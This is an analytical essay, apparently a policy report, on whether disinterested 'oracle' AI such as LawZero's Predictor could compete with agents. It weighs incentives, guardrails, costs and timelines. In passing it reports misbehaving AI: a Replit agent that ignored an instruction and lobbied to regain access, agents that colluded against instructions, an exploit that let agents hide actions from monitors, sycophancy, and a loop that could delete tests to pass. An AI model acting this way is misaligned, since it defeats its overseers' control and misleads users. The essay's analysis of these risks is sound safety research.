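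Choosing models by profit would create a more direct incentive. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets on a prediction market when its AI disagrees with the price. If a company did this, published its forecasts and kept the models that made the most money, it would favour models whose forecasts persuaded other traders, because those forecasts would push prices in the company's favour. The report gives no evidence that FutureSearch selects its models this way.

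Access to question-answering systems is no longer an obstacle. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, demonstrated Autocast, a Metaculus tool that forecasts the answer to almost any question a user enters. Autocast is very close in form to an oracle for yes-or-no questions about the future. To show that it also passes the test on incentives, its developers would have to document how they trained and selected every model it uses.

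### Why protein predictors avoid the problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, with a confidence score for each part. Its developers trained it mainly on structures already measured in laboratories. Measuring a structure can take months or longer, so even an imperfect prediction helps a biologist decide which experiment to do next.

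AlphaFold's predictions don't affect how proteins fold, so in the earlier formula for squared error, neither the expected outcome E(F) nor its variance Var(F) depends on the output o. AlphaFold can therefore score better only by being more accurate, and its developers don't need to hide any answers. The same is true of weather forecasting, since a forecast of rain may change what people wear but doesn't affect whether it rains.

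AlphaFold is also safe partly because it has no information about its readers. It is trained on protein data and outputs coordinates and confidence scores, so it cannot learn which answer a biologist would like to see. A general oracle could not have this protection. To advise on whether two hospitals should merge, for example, it would need information about how managers, doctors and patients respond to advice, and that information would also help it influence them.

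AlphaFold's scoring method can't be applied to questions about hospital mergers either. Laboratories had measured many thousands of protein structures before DeepMind trained AlphaFold, but no comparable archive of correct answers exists for mergers. Each merger happened in different circumstances, and nobody observed what would have happened without it. Developers who want to train a system on such questions usually have to ask people which answer seems better, which again rewards the system for gaining approval.

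### Checked proofs and short verdicts

Mathematics offers a different way around the incentive problem, because a program can check a formal proof, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step.

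Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also checked an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions would be appropriate even if a hostile system had written the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understands the proof. But people can know that the theorem is true without understanding the proof or trusting Claude.

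Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim written in the file, but not that this claim correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. In this case, two tools could compare the claim with a statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. No library contains a formal statement of "this bridge is safe" or "this treatment is worth its cost". Somebody would have to write one, and if they got it wrong, Lean would still accept a valid proof of it.

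Even in mathematics, people have to judge answers that lack a formal proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten unpublished research problems, which needed about 30 expert referees to review the AI systems' solutions. The referees scored correctness separately from exposition, which helps keep a well-written but wrong proof from scoring well overall, but they could still miss an error that a proof checker would catch.

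A checked proof may also contain much more than the theorem needs. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nothing suggests that the longer version hid a message, but it was long enough to contain one. An internal version of Claude wrote it, and the certificate doesn't cover that model's output beyond this one theorem.

Safety classifiers give much shorter answers, such as "allow" or "block", after reading a user's question or another model's reply. If developers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, its verdict can't change the label, so training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. It can still be wrong, because the labels are human judgements and an unfamiliar kind of harm may not resemble any of the examples.

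Software usually acts on a classifier's verdict immediately, without a person deciding what to do. If developers trained a classifier on what happened after its verdicts, rewarding it for fewer reported harms would favour blocking almost everything, while rewarding it for fewer complaints would favour letting more through. LawZero's guardrail has a harder task than an ordinary classifier because it must estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm, which is an open question about the world that can't be fully answered with fixed labels.

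### Did useful assistants make the oracle designs unnecessary?

One view is that the elaborate oracle designs addressed a level of ability that current systems don't have, and that ordinary testing and correction are enough for now. Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed an oracle that wanted to escape and could find a message that would get it released. Chat assistants have answered an enormous number of questions without erasure events or lists of permitted answers, and their best-documented fault of this kind is flattery. Researchers can measure flattery, and developers can respond to it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant excessively flattering.

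LawZero instead treats sycophancy as an early example of what happens when training rewards an answer's consequences. In its view, the effects are modest because current assistants have limited ability to influence people, but training will still reward influence when that ability grows. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so user complaints may not reveal the problem. The withdrawn update also supports LawZero's view, since it reached the public before OpenAI corrected it.

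Both readings fit what has happened so far. People have gotten good answers from assistants that aren't oracles, but those assistants may still have an incentive to influence their users. The disagreement is mainly about whether that incentive becomes more dangerous as models improve.

The first reading would gain support if sycophancy fell steadily as models became more capable, even though developers still trained them on approval. The fall would have to include questions that users can't judge, because otherwise the models might only have learned to flatter people in ways that are harder to notice. Evidence for LawZero's reading would be more capable models winning more approval for wrong answers, or their advice increasingly moving people towards choices that the evidence didn't favour.

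In a direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on human approval and the other only on fixed records, and have both advise people on decisions whose best outcome the researchers already know. If the approval-trained copy led more people to the wrong choice, and the gap widened with larger models, the case for a disinterested design would be much stronger. If there were no gap even in the largest models, developers would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of such a design. Higher user satisfaction would not be evidence for either conclusion, because flattery can satisfy people as well as accurate advice can.

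## Why users and developers chose agents

An oracle that met every safety condition would still have to compete with systems that do the work themselves. Most customers would choose between them based on how much of the job remained after the oracle answered.

### Fixing a software fault

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer has to find and fix the bug. She could ask an oracle, which can write any text but has no access to the shop's computers, or she could use an agent that can read the shop's files, run programs and edit code. The table shows how many steps she has to take herself with each if the first fix fails and the second one works.

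| Stage | With an oracle | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the fault | Describes it and pastes in some code (1) | Describes it (1) |
| Finding the cause | Reads a suggested check, runs it, pastes back the result (3) | None |
| First repair | Reads it, edits the code, runs the tests (3) | None |
| Second repair | Pastes back the error, reads the new repair, edits the code, runs the tests (4) | None |
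| Release | Releases the new version (1) | Reads the change, releases the new version (2) |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

Each further failed repair adds four steps for the oracle's user and none for the agent's.

A faster oracle would hardly help. If each human step takes two minutes and so does each of the oracle's three answers, the repair takes 30 minutes. An oracle that answered instantly would reduce this to 24. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

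1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.2, so even an infinitely fast oracle makes the repair only 1.25 times faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed.

The agent's user spends six minutes on the repair, compared with 24 for the instant oracle's user, but this assumes she can read the finished change in two minutes. If a careful review takes 20, she also spends 24 minutes and saves no time. The oracle's user has less left to review because she has already seen the evidence and both attempted repairs. Part of the agent's advantage may therefore come from people checking less.

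LawZero's Predictor would do less of the job than the oracle in this example, because it returns only probabilities. The programmer or the Explainer would first have to suggest a cause, such as that the shop's software charges again whenever a payment is slow. The Predictor might give that statement a probability of 80%, and the programmer would still have to write the repair.

### The argument over tools and agents

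The disagreement about whether people would settle for advice predates today's chat assistants. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He thought its researchers had wrongly assumed that a very capable AI would have to be an agent.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as his example of a "tool". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. In his description, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in most or all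 modern software, and that nearly all of this software already ran as a tool or easily could.

He did not consider his tool an oracle, because he understood the oracles proposed at the time as confined agents with goals of their own. A tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone, which makes it a precursor to LawZero's disinterested Predictor.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and that people could let it collect some kinds of data itself once they had seen this approach work. Others expected developers to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky answered that developers in such a hurry would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them from launching unsafe agents. That may be right, but it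 implies that tools could lose the race to agents unless somebody enforces those measures.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader pointed out a limit to the Google Maps comparison. Driving directions are easy to follow safely, but the greatest benefits of a very capable system would come from big, complicated plans. People would carry out these plans without really understanding them, so they would provide little check on them.

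Gwern argues that the market pushes tools to become agents. Drivers want to arrive, and advice about the route is only a substitute. Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, players at first added a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this example is better evidence about code with good automatic tests than about tasks like planning a hospital.

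Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose to only communicate, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Acting also helps a system learn. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

An agent can run its own tests. If one of the last 1,000 changes to the shop's code caused the double charges, an agent can test the version halfway through, rule out half the changes and repeat, finding the faulty change in about ten tests. An oracle has to guess from the text it receives or ask the programmer to run all ten.

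However, the claim about the best possible systems is weak evidence of which kind is easier to build, and Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to implement and can take much more computing power to train. Many of the "actions" in the essay are choices inside a computation, such as which part of the input to concentrate on. An oracle can make those choices too, and developers could train it on simulated games. The only actions an oracle must give up are those in the outside world. This is a smaller loss than Gwern suggests, but those actions include much of what a programmer needs.

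The essay's most worrying example for oracle designers is YouTube, whose engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube did better commercially after moving from a system with little incentive to influence users to one that was rewarded for it.

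In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) took a position between the two. He argued that customers want services, such as translation or engineering design, and that many systems with limited tasks could supply them. Some of these systems would be agents, but none would need broad goals of its own. Developers could test the parts separately and use independent systems to check each other's work.

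Drexler agreed that speed would lead people to hand over some decisions, and gave missile guidance and financial trading as examples. He expected them to keep control of strategic decisions, where they have more time and mistakes are more serious. He reasoned that if an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. But he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

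### What has happened since

Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default has not held up well. TIME reported in June 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. He was right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, since users can switch off a chat assistant's tools. But he also thought a tool had no reason to mislead because its instructions contained none. Developers train neural networks instead of writing their instructions, and training on approval can reward misleading answers even if the network only displays text.

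Gwern's prediction looks better. TIME reports that developers now give models problems with checkable answers, such as coding tasks, and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. On a test of real software problems, the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December.

An AI tool's test scores may be a poor guide to how much it improves productivity at work. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools have changed a lot since, so the slowdown probably doesn't apply to current agents. But the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust other self-reported productivity gains.

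Investment figures don't establish how useful agents are either. TIME put the technology giants' spending on AI in 2024 at roughly $200 billion, and The Logic gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as US$852 billion. Both figures cover much more than agents, and a valuation reflects what investors expect to happen.

Companies also appear to hesitate to hand work over completely. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, told The Logic that the "black-box" nature of AI models had held back full adoption because the dangers were potentially catastrophic. He believes the trust gap is widening, as people use the systems without trusting them. Major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI.

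Their caution is understandable. TIME describes a coding agent from Replit that ignored an explicit instruction not to edit a system file. When engineers cut it off from the file, the agent tried to persuade the user to restore its access. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) describes released agents that colluded with each other against explicit instructions.

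Drexler's picture is partly accurate. The forecasting systems described earlier divide a question among many model calls, which resembles his structured services. But the same general model can handle every part, whereas he expected more specialised components. His distinction between fast and slow decisions still seems a good guide to where an oracle could compete. A shop owner who is losing customers every hour because of a fault wants it repaired, while a government deciding where to build a hospital has months to think and will probably want several opinions.

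### What it costs to withhold answers

A cautious oracle also loses customers by refusing to answer. In a hypothetical example, one question in 10,000 would lead to serious harm if answered, and a guardrail withholds 95% of the answers to those questions and 2% of the answers to harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it withholds 95 harmful answers and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 210 harmless answers for every harmful one. When harmful questions are rare, most refusals are false alarms even if the guardrail has a small error rate on harmless questions.

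False alarms would affect security staff, toxicologists and doctors far more often than people who want recipes. If the fault in the shop's software also lets criminals take money, for example, the programmer needs the same details that a criminal would need to exploit it. The oracle can't explain every refusal, because the explanation might contain the dangerous information. A professional who regularly gets no answer will look for another supplier, perhaps one with no guardrail.

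Competition could weaken the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, even if no one changed its threshold. The guardrail counts only the extra risk from releasing an answer, so it would let through an answer that the user could easily get from a rival supplier. That is reasonable for each answer, since withholding it would prevent little harm. But if several suppliers used the same rule, each could release a dangerous answer because the others would.

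### Turning an oracle into an agent

Karnofsky's observation that calculating and acting are separate steps also works in reverse. If a programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", a customer can change it back. The shop's programmer might get tired of copying text and write a short program:

1. Ask the oracle which command is most likely to repair the fault.
2. Run that command.
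3. Add the result to the next question.
4. Repeat until the tests pass.

The oracle still only answers questions, but the oracle and the program together are an agent. A Predictor that returns only probabilities would work too. The program would list possible commands, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to make the tests pass, and run the one with the highest probability.

People who automate things for a living find it natural to build a tool that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act. A systems administrator in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing this routinely and keeping human input to a minimum. The administrator had learned from long experience and many errors how to keep these agents from making a mess, but still got surprises.

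A supplier could forbid such programs in its contract, but it sees only the questions and cannot tell whether a person reads the answers. It could refuse to let software connect to the oracle, but that would drive away businesses that want to build the answers into their own products, and an employee could still paste every answer into a computer unread. Gwern notes that the more people trust such a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

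The customer's program doesn't change how the developers trained the oracle, so a disinterested oracle remains disinterested. But a person no longer decides whether to act. The combined system pursues whatever goal the customer wrote, and an honest oracle can help it achieve even a badly written goal very effectively. In the example, the program stops when the tests pass. If deleting the tests would be the surest way to satisfy that condition, an accurate oracle would give that command the highest probability.

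The supplier may also be tempted to improve the combination by rewarding the oracle for suggestions that repair faults. Customers would pay more for an oracle that helped repair more faults, and the supplier could use the records of their programs to identify which suggestions worked. But this reward would break the rule of consequence-invariance. YouTube made a similar change when it gave up pure prediction for something that performed better.

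LawZero answers part of this by proposing that separate, auditable code handle its system's searches and tool use. Such code would have advantages over an agent whose goals are hidden in a neural network. An inspector can read the four steps above, notice that they don't forbid deleting tests, and add a rule. Operators can also record every command, limit which ones the program may run, and stop it at any point.

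But someone who reads the program can learn its goal without learning what it will do, because almost all the complexity is in the oracle's answers. The same four steps could repair a web page or attack a bank, depending on the question. The reply also applies only to code that somebody inspects. LawZero can audit its own program and might require audits from its partners, but it would have little control over what other customers built unless it sold only the complete system, including the guardrail, and ran it on its own computers.

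### Who would pay for an oracle

So far, LawZero has relied on donors and governments. By TIME's figures, its initial funding was about 0.015% of what the technology giants had spent on AI the year before. LawZero (2025) later announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named scientific research and drug discovery among the fields where Scientist AI could help. Those uses suit an oracle because a laboratory will test a promising compound before anybody takes it.

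The Canadian and German commitment of up to CAD 300 million is much larger. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero will use it to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", so the government's reasons go beyond safety. The sum is still about a thousandth of what the technology giants spent in 2024. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

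Public money lets LawZero avoid the commercial pressures that push developers to turn tools into agents. Bengio stresses that LawZero has no shareholders, and it can turn down a product that would sell well but break its training rules. However, public funding doesn't give users a reason to choose an oracle when an agent would complete the task for them.

Some customers might have such a reason. A company that can't insure an agent might pay for a system that makes the risk acceptable to an insurer. The Logic cites a forecast by Precedence Research that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will grow by nearly 500%, to US$21 billion, by 2035. This forecast is speculative and covers far more than oracles. It mostly suggests that companies will pay to improve the safety of AI systems they already want.

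### A guardrail for other companies' agents

LawZero's current plan fits that market. In July 2026, Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told The Logic that LawZero saw "multiple pathways" for customers to eventually use its work. Besides the guardrail for existing models, she imagined companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, building LawZero's methods into their own products. She said that "maybe at the end" there would be a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

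LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, seemed untroubled by the possibility that nobody would buy its product. He said his colleagues would open champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that LawZero's product was only 10% better. LawZero is a non-profit whose aim is safety, so it could succeed by its own standard without ever offering the public an oracle.

Be Giant names Claude and Gemini among the systems that the guardrail would watch. The guardrail would let customers keep the speed of these agents only if it rarely blocked harmless actions. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions to finish a job and the guardrail blocks an average of one in 200, about 63% of jobs would be interrupted at least once, assuming the errors are independent. To keep interruptions to 5% of jobs, the guardrail could block only about one harmless action in 3,900. If a person has to review each blocked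 action, much of the delay from involving people would return.

If a guardrail as smart as the agent it watches also used as much computing power per action, it would double the cost of running the system. Companies might accept that cost for an agent that moves money or controls machinery, but probably not for one that sorts e-mail. TIME reports that Bengio also sees a need for regulation to ensure that companies adopt safe practices. A legal requirement could create a market for guardrails that would not arise from customer demand alone.

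Whether this would count as deploying an oracle depends on what LawZero sells. Inside the guardrail, the Predictor would only estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. If LawZero trained it as planned, it would have no incentive to steer events. It would also need broad knowledge, because agents work in almost every field. But software would act on its estimates immediately, so the product would do more than answer questions. The public could use agents that the Predictor monitors but could not ask it questions.

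The guardrail would therefore count as a deployed safety system with an oracle-like component under the standard set out at the beginning. It would still give LawZero experience of running a Predictor at scale, and perhaps the income to develop it further. But it would also make agents safer and easier to insure, removing one of the main reasons a customer might choose an oracle instead. LawZero could avoid that outcome by building a second product that lets people put their own questions to the same Predictor.

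## How long it could take to deploy an oracle

Lead time is the time between deciding to build a product and making it available to ordinary users. For Scientist AI, it began no later than June 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero, and The Logic dates the start of his work on Scientist AI to spring 2024. In early December 2026, LawZero still described Scientist AI on its home page as in development.

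### The work that remains

The table divides the remaining work into five parts.

| Part | Status in late 2026 | What must come first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Published requirements, but no finished algorithm | A reliable rule for separating facts from claims | Research, then computing |
| Training method that works at scale | A training target and proofs, but no published results from a trained Predictor | Prepared data and small models that work | Research, then money and computing |
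| Guardrail | A published formula for withholding answers, and simpler classifiers in use elsewhere | A definition of harm and accurate estimates of rare harms | Research for the estimates, money for the rest |
| Tests that support a release decision | Usable tests of accuracy, but no accepted test of disinterest | A trained Predictor and a measurable substitute for "dangerous" | Research, computing and waiting for outcomes |
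| Product with users | A demonstration planned for 2027 | A working Predictor and a decision about what to sell | Money and customers |

How long deployment takes depends almost entirely on data preparation, for which Bengio and colleagues "do not provide a completed algorithm". Cost isn't the main obstacle. Meta trained Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for narrowly defined questions released in October 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). At that price, a model could read all 15 trillion tokens once and label each passage as a fact or a claim for about $1.5 million. Rewriting the passages would cost more, but LawZero could afford even $15 million.

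Developers still need a rule to give the model and evidence that the model applies it correctly. If the text yields 100 billion records and the model wrongly labels 1% of them as facts when they are only claims, the dataset will contain a billion such errors. They might do little damage if scattered at random, but if they were concentrated in one subject, such as medicine, they could mislead the Predictor about that whole subject.

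Some of the work can happen in parallel. Engineers can write the Scaffold's code with an ordinary language model standing in for the Predictor, while experts define the harms that the guardrail should prevent. But nobody can search for dangerous Predictors until LawZero has trained some Predictors, and searching among small ones may not reveal how large ones behave.

### LawZero's money, staff and computing

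LawZero started with US$30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents*. Be Giant gives the figure as $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. By July 2026 the staff had grown to roughly 40. Ramadori told The Logic that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years after.

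Nvidia donated computing resources the same month, but LawZero didn't disclose how much. The commitment from Canada and Germany in September was for up to CAD 300 million, or roughly US$220 million. LawZero plans to set up its own computing infrastructure with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, but its announcement doesn't include the size or opening date.

These sums are small compared with the cost of leading models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over three times LawZero's launch funding. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. Revenue isn't the same as training spending, but at that rate Anthropic takes in LawZero's launch funding every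 four hours and the full government commitment in little more than a day.

As a rough budget, if the governments pay all the new money over five years, US$44 million would be available each year. Employing 100 people at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, leaving $19 million for computing. If an hour on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, costs $2, that would pay for 9.5 million chip-hours a year. Meta reported using about 1.5 million chip-hours to train the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and about 31 million for the version with 405 billion.

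On these assumptions, LawZero could train about six of the smaller models a year, or one of the larger models about every three years. The larger model was among the strongest open models in July 2024 but had fallen far behind by late 2026. LawZero therefore has enough money to test whether its method works on small models, but far too little to match the leading developers. Nvidia's donation and the further billions that Bengio hopes to raise could change this.

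A search found no delivery date from LawZero. On its research page, LawZero describes a "multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI" but gives no dates for the steps. The plan to demonstrate working products in 2027 comes from Be Giant, and a demonstration would not necessarily give the public access.

LawZero has also shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect earlier. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from November 2026, Bengio said this was because he now expected things to go wrong sooner than he had thought before that year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. LawZero wants to show that developers can train AI systems in a way that doesn't lead almost systematically to reward hacking.

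This makes a demonstration in 2027 more plausible, but it may delay a general oracle. A system that completes its tasks without cheating may still be unable to answer questions on every subject. In July, LawZero also listed agentic extensions of the Predictor among its current research directions, so about 40 people were already dividing their time among several goals.

### Which parts more money would speed up

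More money would speed up any part of the work that people already know how to do. LawZero could rewrite text on more machines, pay toxicologists and security experts to assess test scenarios, and train larger models once small ones worked.

It would also help with testing. Showing that fewer than about 1% of trained Predictors are dangerous would take 300 training runs. At $2 per chip-hour, a model like the smallest Llama 3.1 costs about $2.9 million to train, so 300 runs would cost almost $900 million. The whole Canadian and German commitment would pay for about 75. Testers could use much smaller models, but they would then learn less about the product.

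Other parts depend on a discovery. More money doesn't guarantee that a Predictor trained on rewritten text will be well calibrated, or that somebody will invent a convincing test of disinterest, but it can pay for several attempts at once. If one approach to data preparation has a 20% chance of working, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. The real gain would be smaller, because the attempts might all fail for the same reason.

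Some tests also have a minimum duration, because no budget can make the outcome of a forecast arrive any sooner.

Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero originally planned to begin with open-source models and scale up later through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. Doing a large training run earlier could waste most of the money if the data preparation turned out to be flawed.

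### How long earlier methods took

Earlier AI methods reached the public after anything from a few weeks to more than five years.

| Method | Starting point | Public availability | Time | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Paper, 12 June 2017 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | Developers could add it to finished models |
| Transformer, the network design behind most language models | Paper, 12 June 2017 | Google Search starts using BERT, a transformer model, 25 October 2019 | 2 years 4 months | Google already had the money, the computers and the users |
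| AlphaFold | First win in a prediction contest, 2 December 2018 | Public database, 22 July 2021 | 2 years 7 months | Laboratories had already measured many correct answers |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Paper, 31 January 2025 | Use with Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Under 4 months | Much of the work came before the paper |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | Limited preview, 29 September 2026 | General release, 22 October 2026 | 23 days | OpenAI already had the underlying model |

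Learning from human feedback is the closest comparison, since it also changed what developers reward. But it was more developed at the start. In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors described a working system that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. LawZero hasn't published a comparable demonstration.

The predicted date therefore depends on which LawZero milestone corresponds to that paper. Adding five years and five months to the Scientist AI proposal of February 2025 gives the summer of 2030. Counting from a successful demonstration in 2027 gives 2032 or 2033.

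Human feedback also took little computing to add. OpenAI reported in 2022 that this stage of training took about 60 petaflop/s-days for its largest model, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3, the model it started from. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from the beginning on new data, so LawZero would also have to pay for the initial training, which takes far more computing.

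The table looks more encouraging than it should because all five methods in it succeeded. Armstrong and O'Rourke published the counterfactual oracle, also in 2017, and nine years later nobody appears to have deployed it. A fair sample would include the many methods from that year that never became products and so have no lead time to report.

### Estimates for three kinds of system

The ranges below are counted from the end of 2026. They are the author's estimates, informed by the cases above, not calculated with a model. The guardrail has two rows because LawZero could build it in two very different ways.

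| Target | Author's estimate | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow oracle with checkable answers | 1–3 years | Whether a developer wants to build one and open its training records to auditors |
| Guardrail built on an existing open model | 1–2 years | Whether customers accept it without the safety argument for the Predictor |
| Guardrail built on a Predictor trained from the beginning | 3–6 years | How soon data preparation works |
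| General oracle near the best models | 5–12 years, if the research problems have solutions | Whether success with small models brings money on the scale of the leading developers |

**Narrow oracle.** AlphaFold is already a narrow oracle for proteins, so this estimate is for a new public product in another field, such as forecasting river levels. Developers have plenty of past records for such a product, and the interface would be easy to build. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service for questions with bounded answers. For example, a developer can send it a photograph of a returned product and ask for the probability of visible damage, a choice among options such as refund or repair, or a score for the severity of the damage.

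The Decisions API's list of options closely resembles that of a low-bandwidth oracle, but the API isn't an oracle. OpenAI built it on GPT-6 Luna, a general language model, so it may have whatever habits that model learned in training. OpenAI also sells it to companies whose applications and agents act on its answers. A developer that wanted a narrow oracle would have to train a model only on fixed records and let an auditor see how it was trained. A committed developer might manage this in a year. Most of the time range reflects doubt about whether any developer will choose to do it.

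If LawZero adapts an open model, it could have a guardrail in use by 2028. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen questions and answers for dangerous content, show that such a product can be practical. In tests, an updated version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

But an open model has learned to imitate people, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid, so their safety argument wouldn't cover it. The customer would be buying another classifier, perhaps a better one. A guardrail that the argument does cover can't be deployed until contextualization, training and at least some of the tests are done. If a convincing method of preparing the data appeared in 2027, the estimate would drop to about two to four years.

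**General oracle.** Adding up the stages gives a range of 4.5 to 12 years. Getting convincing results from small models might take one to three years, scaling up another two to four, testing for a release decision one to four, and turning the system into a product six months to a year. Some of the testing could overlap with the scaling, but the leading models would also keep improving during that time.

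How much their improvement matters depends on how good the oracle has to be. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that trend continues and applies to Predictors, a model that matches the best of late 2026 and costs $1 billion to train then would cost about $16 million four years later. LawZero could afford that, and an oracle of 2026 quality might take only four to nine years. But a deployed oracle has to be nearly as good as the best models of its own time, and those may still cost billions of dollars to train.

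The range of 5 to 12 years also assumes that every research problem has a solution. If contextualization, training at scale and a test of disinterest each have an independent 70% chance of working by 2038, the chance that all three work is 34%. At 80% each, it is 51%. The author therefore estimates that a general oracle is somewhat less likely than not to be available by the end of 2038, even with enough money. Nobody has good evidence for the individual probabilities, and a successful small Predictor would justify raising them considerably.

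### AI systems that do research

AI systems could shorten all these estimates by doing part of the work. A small team at Anthropic built Scion, an internal replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub, in five months, and Zvi reports that the amount of code written at the company is still rising exponentially. This is evidence of faster software engineering, which would help LawZero with its Scaffold and its data program, but it doesn't show that AI systems can find a reliable way to separate facts from claims.

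Some of LawZero's open problems are mathematical and may suit AI systems particularly well. One is to work out how the formal definition of consequence-invariance relates to the plain rule that training must not reward consequences. A program could check any formal proof an AI system proposed, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem captured the plain rule.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI systems could speed up the deployment of an oracle, just as it limits how much an instant oracle could speed up a software repair. Suppose a general oracle would take nine years to deploy, with six years spent on programming, mathematics and analysis, and three on training runs, waiting for outcomes, and negotiating over money and access. If AI systems did the first kind of work four times faster, the project would take 4.5 years. Even if they did it instantly, the project would still take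 three years.

Relying on agents also creates a safety problem. LawZero doubts that current training methods produce trustworthy systems, yet it might use systems trained this way to write the program that prepares the Predictor's data. A small bias in that program could affect billions of records. Agents also don't always stay within the limits set for them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

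LawZero would therefore need to spend some of the time it saved checking the agents' work. Its competitors would have the same help, and the leading ones could run many more agents. With that help, LawZero could have a working Predictor years sooner, but the Predictor could still end up further behind the best models.

### What the 2026 pauses imply for demand

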